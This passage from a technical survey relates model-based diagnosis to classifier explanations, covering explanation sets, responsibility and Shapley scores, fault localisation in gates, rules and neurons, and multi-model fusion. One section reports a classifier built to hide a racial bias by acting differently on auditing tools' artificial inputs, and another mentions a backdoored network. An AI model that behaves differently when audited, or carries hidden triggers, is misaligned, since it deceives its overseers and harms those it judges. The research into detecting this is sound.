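Σᵢ∈Δ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ).

Setting pᵢ = 1/(1 + e^wᵢ), with natural logarithms, makes each term equal to wᵢ. The program then ranks the CXps by total cost, although the "probabilities" are fictitious. If gills cost 3 and teeth and length cost 1 each, {2, 4} comes first with a total of 2. Because the formula adds the costs, it cannot represent two changes that cost less together than separately, just as the original cannot account for parts that tend to fail together.

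The ranking also has a different meaning. Diagnoses are ranked by probability, which can mislead about the facts, as it did with A1. The costs used to rank CXps depend on the user, so two applicants may reasonably put the same CXps in opposite orders.

The same problem of choice arises for AXps. Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, mention an earlier proposal to select one AXp according to the user's preferences, but they think a single AXp leaves out too much. In their example, a bank approves a loan if the applicant is over 20 and wants it for education, or has a credit score above 700, or has more than 50,000 in the bank. An applicant who meets every condition has three AXps: {age, purpose}, {credit} and {balance}. If the bank shows her only the first, she cannot tell that her credit score would have been enough by itself. They therefore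 combine all the AXps into one score per feature.

### Responsibility

Bertossi takes his score from the theory of actual causes, which came up with the consistency classifier. The responsibility of an actual cause is

1/(1 + |Γ|),

where Γ is its smallest contingency set, the other components that must be abnormal along with it. Components that are not actual causes score 0.

By his Proposition 1, an actual cause and a minimal contingency set for it together form a minimal diagnosis. For a prediction, the minimal diagnoses are the CXps, so a feature's responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest CXp that contains it. In the dolphin example, gills form a CXp on their own and score 1. Teeth and length form a CXp together, so each scores 1/2. The beak is in no CXp and scores 0.

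Bertossi defines the score for two-valued features and warns that extending it to features with more values is not trivial. Length has three values, but Ab(4) has only two, so applying the definition to the abnormality variables avoids this difficulty. The resulting score is coarser, because it does not reflect that when the animal has few teeth, only one of the two other lengths changes the class.

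Bertossi would also like to use responsibility in device diagnosis, to find the most relevant components early. This could mislead. In the multiplier example, once both outputs are known, A1 and M1 score 1 and the other three parts score 1/2, but the broken parts are M2 and A2. Responsibility measures how few changes could account for an observation, which is not evidence about which changes took place. This problem does not arise when explaining a prediction, because none of the changes took place.

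### Shapley values

Létoffé and colleagues build their score on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a group achieves among its members. Fix the features one at a time, in random order, at their values in v. At some point the fixed features guarantee the class for the first time. The Shapley value of a feature is the proportion of orders in which that feature completes the guarantee. As a formula, with m features,

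Sv(i) = Σ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)!/m! × (ν(S ∪ {i}) − ν(S)),

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and ν(S) is 1 if S is a weak AXp and 0 otherwise.

For the dolphin we can leave out the beak, which never completes anything, and list the six orders of the other features.

| Order | Feature that completes the guarantee |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | 2 |
| 1, 4, 2 | 4 |
| 2, 1, 4 | 1 |
| 2, 4, 1 | 1 |
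| 4, 1, 2 | 1 |
| 4, 2, 1 | 1 |

Gills therefore get 2/3, teeth and length 1/6 each, and the beak 0.

This ranking agrees with the ranking by responsibility because the example is simple. Gills are a CXp by themselves and belong to both AXps, teeth and length are interchangeable, and the beak is irrelevant. The two rankings differ for the loan. Its CXps are {age, credit, balance} and {purpose, credit, balance}, so every feature has a responsibility of 1/3. The Shapley value is 1/12 for age and for purpose, but 5/12 for credit and for balance, because either of these secures the loan alone.

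Biradar and colleagues also define a feature's "responsibility index", as 1 divided by the size of the smallest AXp that contains the feature. Bertossi's score has nearly the same name but is based on the dual notion, contrastive explanations. Biradar and colleagues also study simpler measures, including the number of AXps in which a feature occurs.

| Score | Gills | Teeth, length | Beak | Credit, balance | Age, purpose |
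|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility (Bertossi) | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Responsibility index (Biradar and colleagues) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Number of AXps | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 0 | 5/12 | 1/12 |

The Shapley value stays the same if we replace weak AXps with weak CXps and ask which feature, once free, first allows another class. For any order of the features, let S be the features before i and T those after it. Feature i completes a weak AXp if S ∪ {i} is one and S is not. Because a set is a weak AXp exactly when its complement is not a weak CXp, T is then not a weak CXp but T ∪ {i} is. So i completes a weak CXp in the reverse order. Since each order has exactly one reverse, i completes a weak AXp and a weak CXp in the same proportion of orders. The same score can therefore be used for both "why" and "what would change it".

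SHAP uses the same formula, but its ν(S) is the expected output of the classifier when the features in S are fixed. For the dolphin, with all 24 animals equally likely, it gives 17/36 for gills, 1/18 each for teeth and length, and 0 for the beak, the same ranking as before. For other classifiers, SHAP's scores can be badly misleading. In one of Létoffé and colleagues' decision trees, the first of three features guarantees the class by itself and the other two are irrelevant, but SHAP gives the first feature 0 and the others 0.083 and −0.5. If ν(S) is defined using weak AXps instead of expected values, a feature scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant, and the classes don't have to be numbers.

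The two methods often disagree in practice as well. Létoffé and colleagues compared the methods' rankings of the most important features on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). The average score was 0.84 on a small iris dataset and close to 0 on images of handwritten digits. Both rankings were approximate, because computing exact Shapley values usually takes too much computation.

Biradar and colleagues tested their scores on a classifier designed to conceal a bias. It predicted reoffending from race alone for ordinary inputs, but used harmless features for inputs that looked artificial, such as those that scoring tools generate to probe a model. SHAP ranked race first for 42 per cent of defendants, while the count of AXps ranked it first for 87 per cent. In a similar test against LIME, another popular scoring tool, LIME ranked race first for 0 per cent and the count of AXps for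 85 per cent.

### Does the reduction only rename things?

One could object that the classifier has very little in common with a faulty device, and that "minimal conflict set" is just a second name for an AXp. The features aren't faulty, the observation is false, there is no actual diagnosis to find, and the proof that the sets coincide takes a few lines. Ignatiev and colleagues proved the duality for classifiers without any abnormality predicate, and Slaney regards Reiter's theorem as a trivial corollary of a fact about finite sets.

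That is correct as a claim about the sets, but a second name is useful when results are already known under it. Létoffé and colleagues trace the duality between AXps and CXps to Reiter's work and say that this duality plays a key role in listing explanations. Bertossi and Salimi's complexity results came from a similar link between diagnosis and databases. Using fictitious fault probabilities to search for low-weight CXps also borrows from diagnosis, on a smaller scale.

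The parts of model-based diagnosis that depend only on consistency carry over to classifiers, but the cycle of measuring, updating probabilities and measuring again, which is a large part of what makes diagnosis useful to engineers, does not. No one has yet tested whether the remaining algorithms would improve on those that explainability researchers already have.

Bertossi points out that explainability researchers have neglected consistency-based diagnosis. The differences above may be part of the reason, since researchers who wanted the duality could get it from the theory of inconsistent formulas and had no use for measurements. Bertossi expects the connection to be fruitful, but he supports this with small worked examples and the earlier database results, and he writes that the work has "barely started to scratch the surface".

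## Taking the classifier's own parts as the components

When the features are the components, no diagnosis can identify an error inside the classifier. Bertossi and Marques-Silva both assume that the classifier works, so if a prediction is wrong because the classifier is flawed, their encodings still return a list of input values. To look for the flaw, we have to treat parts of the classifier as components.

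### Four gates and a trusted label

Bertossi's four-input circuit has a NOT gate, an inner AND gate (AND1), an OR gate, and an output AND gate (AND2). The signals between the gates are s₁, s₂ and s₃.

| Gate | Behaviour if normal | Output at (1, 0, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| NOT | s₁ = ¬x₂ | 1 |
| AND1 | s₂ = s₁ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₄ | 0 |
| OR | s₃ = x₂ ∨ s₂ | 0 |
| AND2 | output = x₁ ∧ s₃ | 0 |

In SD, each gate's behaviour is conditional on the gate being normal, for example ¬Ab(OR) → (s₃ ↔ x₂ ∨ s₂). SD is therefore a weak fault model. Suppose a trusted source tells us that the correct label of (1, 0, 1, 0) is 1. Obs then consists of the four input values and the output 1.

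If AND1 is normal, it outputs 0, because x₄ = 0. Both inputs to the OR gate are then 0, so a normal OR gate outputs 0, and a normal AND2 also outputs 0. The label requires 1, so {AND1, OR, AND2} is a conflict set. It is the only minimal one, because if any of the three gates may be abnormal, it can output a 1 that any later gates pass on. The minimal diagnoses are therefore {AND1}, {OR} and {AND2}. The NOT gate is in none of them, because a normal AND1 outputs 0 whatever the NOT gate outputs.

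With features as components, the same input and the same required output gave the minimal diagnoses {2} and {4}, which are changes to the input. The gate diagnoses consist of parts of the circuit that would have to behave differently. They also depend on the wiring. The NOT gate is unnecessary, because x₁ ∧ (x₂ ∨ (x₃ ∧ x₄)) is the same function. A circuit without it has the same AXps and CXps for every input, but one fewer component.

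### The observation as a requirement

The label 1 can be either a measured output or the correct output. If a technician measured 1 at the output of a physical circuit, a gate is broken, as in the adder. If the circuit outputs 0, as its description implies, but should have output 1, then every gate behaves as described, and an abnormal gate is one whose design is wrong. The second case is the relevant one for classifiers.

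In both cases the observation comes from outside the classifier. Unlike in the feature encoding, there is nothing to diagnose if the trusted label agrees with the output.

If the designer made a single mistake, it is in one of the three diagnosed gates, so evidence against one gate makes the others less suspect. More labelled inputs can supply such evidence. Diagnosis from several observations at once is an established problem, studied in *Model Based Diagnosis of Multiple Observations with Implicit Hitting Sets* (2017). For the circuit, we give each input its own copy of the signals s₁, s₂ and s₃, while all inputs share the four abnormality values. Each row of the table adds one labelled input to the original one.

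| Added input | Circuit's output | Correct label | New minimal conflict set | Minimal diagnoses left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | {OR, AND2} | {OR}, {AND2} |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | {AND2} | {AND2} |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | none | {AND1}, {OR}, {AND2} |

At (1, 1, 0, 0), a normal OR gate outputs 1 because x₂ = 1, so AND1 cannot be the only faulty gate. At (0, 1, 1, 0), a normal AND2 outputs 0 because x₁ = 0, so AND2 must be faulty. The input (1, 0, 0, 0) is correctly classified and does not rule out any diagnosis.

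A weak fault model lets an abnormal output gate produce whatever label each input requires, so {AND2} remains a diagnosis whatever labelled inputs we observe. We can make it possible to rule out {AND2} by assuming that an abnormal gate still computes some fixed function of its inputs.

Under that assumption, (1, 0, 0, 0) leaves {AND1} as the only minimal diagnosis. If AND1 is normal, it outputs 0 at both (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 0), since x₄ = 0. The OR gate and AND2 then receive the same signals in both cases, so the circuit must output the same label for both. The correct labels are 1 and 0, so AND1 must be wrong. No other gate has to be wrong, because the circuit would produce both correct labels if AND1 ignored x₄.

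### Rules as components

The rules of a decision list can also be components. Suppose a biologist establishes that the animal (0, 1, 1, 2) is not a dolphin, so its correct class is 0. A normal rule applies exactly when its condition holds, while an abnormal rule may or may not apply and may predict either class. The first two rules together force class 1, so they form the only minimal conflict set, and each rule alone is a minimal diagnosis. Either the rule about gills should have covered this animal, or the rule about teeth should not have made it a dolphin. The biologist can read both rules and judge which is mistaken.

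We could also make each rule's condition and class separate components. *Modeling State in Software Debugging of VHDL-RTL Designs*, which is about diagnosing programs that describe hardware, calls the choice of components the crucial decision in building a model from code. Smaller components locate an error more precisely, but there are more of them, and diagnosis takes considerably longer.

### What is a neuron supposed to do?

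A neuron adds up its inputs aᵢ with weights wᵢ, adds a constant b, and applies a fixed function σ. The only statement of normal behaviour we can write for neuron j is therefore

¬Ab(j) → hⱼ = σ(Σᵢ wᵢaᵢ + b),

where hⱼ is its output, or activation. Training chose the weights, and no design document says what the neuron is for. A designer can compare AND1 with what the circuit was meant to do, and a biologist can dispute a rule about teeth, but this formula only records what the neuron already computes. To call the neuron abnormal means merely that the network would give the required label if the neuron output something else.

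Under a weak fault model, far too many neurons are diagnoses on their own. In a network with two classes, the score of each class is a weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer, and the network predicts the class with the higher score. If neuron j in that layer is abnormal, its activation hⱼ may be any number. The difference between the two scores changes in proportion to hⱼ, unless the neuron has equal weights for both classes. So some value of hⱼ produces the required label, and {j} is a minimal diagnosis. This holds for almost every neuron in the layer and for every misclassified input, so these diagnoses do not show where the error arose.

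The claim that almost any late neuron is a diagnosis needs qualifying for other networks. Many neurons use a function σ that never outputs a negative number, and some of these cannot change the scores enough in the required direction. A very large activation also gives the highest score to the class for which the neuron has the largest weight, so with ten classes it can force only one of them. The claim is therefore fair if the observation is only that the class is not c, but too strong if one particular label out of ten is required. The output neuron of the required class is always a diagnosis by itself, just as AND2 was.

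The nearest published result concerns weights rather than activations. For simple networks, *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) gives exact formulas for the smallest change to the final layer's weights that flips the label of one fixed input.

Limiting an abnormal neuron to activations that it can actually reach makes the diagnosis more informative. Suppose a network predicts class 1 when

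h₁ − 2h₂ + 0.5h₃ − 1 > 0.

The activations for some input are 1, 1 and 2, so the sum is −1 and the class is 0, but the correct label is 1. The ranges in the table are the activations that occur on realistic inputs.

| Neuron | Activation | Needed for class 1 | Reachable range | Diagnosis within the range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | above 2 | 0 to 1.5 | no |
| 2 | 1 | below 0.5 | 0.8 to 2 | no |
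| 3 | 2 | above 4 | 0 to 5 | yes |

Without the ranges, each neuron alone is a diagnosis. With the ranges, only neuron 3 is, because neurons 1 and 2 together can raise the sum to at most −0.1. The ranges amount to a strong fault model, but they do not supply a specification. We therefore learn only that neuron 3 could have corrected the label, not that it caused the error.

### Minimal circuits and blocking sets

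Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a restriction of this kind. They look for a small part of a network that accounts for its behaviour on given inputs. Researchers call such a part a circuit, though it is not an electronic one. To test a circuit, they overwrite, or "patch", all activations outside it. The circuit is faithful if its output stays within a tolerance δ of the full network's output.

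In diagnostic terms, the components are neurons, or filters in image networks. SD describes the network's computation and allows an abnormal component to take any activation that some input from a chosen neighbourhood would produce. Obs is the statement that the output differs from the full network's by more than δ. A faithful circuit is a conflict set. The diagnoses are groups of components whose altered activations can destroy faithfulness, which Hadad and colleagues call blocking sets. They prove that a smallest hitting set of all the blocking sets is a smallest faithful circuit, and vice versa. This is another case of the general duality. As with features, Obs is false, because the method only explains what the network does.

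The duality requires faithfulness to be monotone. This always held for features, but here it depends on how activations are patched. A common method sets every patched activation to 0, which is a strong fault model because an abnormal part cannot behave normally. In one of the paper's examples, a network computes x₂ by combining the outputs of several parts with exclusive-or. Part v₁ outputs x₂, while v₂ and v₃ both output x₁. The circuit {v₁} is faithful and {v₁, v₂} is not, but {v₁, v₂, v₃} is, because the two copies of x₁ cancel. Removing any one part from {v₁, v₂, v₃} makes it unfaithful, so a search that deletes one part at a time stops there and misses the smaller faithful circuit {v₁}.

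Hadad and colleagues show that faithfulness is monotone under two conditions. The neighbourhood that supplies the patched activations must include the inputs on which they test the circuit, and combining activations from different inputs must produce activations that are also reachable. The second condition is hard to meet because the neurons of a real network respond to the same input, so their activations tend to vary together.

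The experiments use a neural network verifier as the solver. One network classifies handwritten digits and has 31 neurons that can belong to a circuit. The researchers extracted circuits for 100 batches of three images each by trying to drop each neuron once. The neighbourhood limits how far each pixel of an image may change.

| Largest change to a pixel | Average size of a circuit (neurons) |
|---|---|
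| 0.005 | 11.3 |
| 0.01 | 17.0 |
| 0.05 | 23.2 |

The more freedom the patched neurons have, the more of the network has to stay fixed, until the circuit includes most of the network. When the patched neurons were set to zero, the circuits had 20 neurons on average, and only 58 per cent of those the verifier could decide passed the test for changes of up to 0.01. Finding a circuit with the guarantee takes about 12 minutes, compared with a tenth of a second without it.

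In a separate test on 50 single images, the researchers listed blocking sets of up to three neurons, which took thousands of verifier calls per image. Because the list is incomplete, its smallest hitting set gives only a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. In some runs, dropping neurons one at a time produced a circuit that matched this bound, so it was as small as possible. The largest network had 72 filters, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification does not yet work for state-of-the-art models.

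### Locating faults in trained networks

Research on repairing networks starts from real errors, so its observations are true requirements, but it usually lacks a logical system description. *FairFLRep* (2025) describes an approach taken from software testing, where a statement is suspicious if many failing tests run it and few passing tests do. For a network, the components are the weights leading into the last layer, and the observations are inputs that the network classified correctly or incorrectly. The method computes how strongly each weight affects the output and how much changing it would reduce the error, instead of using SD and consistency checks. It considers only the last layer to keep the search small, which is reasonable, but it will nearly always find something to change there, wherever the error arose.

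Requiring one change to satisfy many labelled inputs makes the task harder, as the consistency assumption did for the gates. *WARP* (2026) takes one dense layer before the final one and computes the smallest change to its weights that corrects a set of misclassified inputs and preserves the predictions for another set. The network, approximated by linear formulas, is the system description, and the two sets of labels are the observations. *WARP* avoids the final layer because, when there are few classes, it has too few weights to meet many requirements at once. This obstacle to repair would be useful for diagnosis, because a layer that cannot meet all the requirements is not a diagnosis by itself. However, *WARP* chooses its layer in advance and does not use failures to rule layers out.

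A specification can also come from a second model. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) requires a clean model as well as the faulty one. It compares the two on an input that the faulty model gets wrong, and narrows the search from layers to neurons to single weights. In one example, the network contains a backdoor, a hidden flaw that a particular trigger sets off, and the search ends at one filter in a late layer. Defining "normal" as "as in the clean model" gives a real standard, but someone who has a clean model could often just use it. *DeepProv* (2025) needs only one model. It represents the network as a graph of neurons or layers, compares the graph's activity on ordinary inputs with its activity on inputs designed to fool the network, and proposes changes to activations. Its standard is the network's ordinary behaviour, although unusual activity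 need not be the cause of a mistake.

Ozgunay, Travé-Massuyès and colleagues (2026), in *An Explainable GNN Framework for Component-Level Anomaly Diagnosis*, use data from a plant's normal operation to learn a graph of which sensors influence which. This graph is SD, the influences are the components, and the sensors with abnormal readings are the observation. The method derives minimal conflict sets and hitting sets from these, much as Reiter did. When a cooling-water valve stuck in a simulated chemical plant, the top-ranked diagnosis was the influence of cooling-water flow on reactor temperature. The paper examines the diagnoses for only three faults. It properly applies Reiter's theory using a neural network, but it diagnoses the plant and assumes the network is correct.

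One can also look for the fault in the developers' choices rather than in the trained network. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) tested tools that do this. The components are settings such as the learning rate, the loss function or the number of layers, and the observation is that the model performs badly. Most of the tools use predefined rules of thumb to link symptoms during training to likely causes. The benchmark contained 25 faults the researchers had planted, as well as real ones.

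The best existing tool found 31 per cent of the known faults on average. Kim and colleagues then searched for other changes that worked as well as the known repairs, and when they counted those as correct too, the best score rose to 61 per cent. GPT-4, a language model since replaced by much stronger ones, reached 91 per cent. The score rose from 31 to 61 per cent because several diagnoses can be correct repairs at the same time, just as several contrastive explanations can be correct. The diagnoses are still rivals as accounts of what went wrong, since the researchers planted a particular fault.

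### Whole models that contradict each other

Comparing several classifiers can reveal errors without a trusted label or any account of how the classifiers work inside. If one model reports a vehicle and another reports a pedestrian at the same spot, at least one of them is wrong. *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models* (Leiva, Ngu and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea, with pairs of a model and a class as the components, such as "model 3's reports of vehicles". The program decides which pairs to accept. The observations are the models' predictions. SD contains the rule that an object has only one class, and rules, learned from each model's training data, about when its reports are suspect. In the vehicle and pedestrian example, the two pairs form a conflict set, and rejecting either one resolves it.

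Unlike Reiter's method, the program allows a limited share of contradictions to remain. Within that limit, it chooses the selection that assigns the most labels, whereas Reiter's method looks for a minimal set of rejections. The researchers combined six object detectors, each specialised in one kind of weather, on 15 sets of simulated aerial images with mixed weather. They measured success by F1 score, which combines the share of reports that are correct with the share of objects found. The exact version of the method beat the best single detector on every set, by 13.6 per cent on average. On one of the hardest sets, it scored 0.21, compared with 0.18 for the best detector and 0.05 for a majority vote.

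The rules for identifying suspect reports originally needed expert knowledge, such as the usual size of a vehicle. *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (Leiva, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead learns them from each model's internal representations. A report is suspect if its representation lies far from typical training examples of the reported class or close to those of another. With six newer detectors, the method was no better than the best form of majority voting on unaltered predictions. It did better than voting when an attacker made a minority of the models agree on wrong labels. With 90 per cent of the labels flipped, it scored 0.42 on average, compared with 0.35 for voting. Both experiments matched or filtered the detections using the true positions of the objects, which a system in the field would not have.
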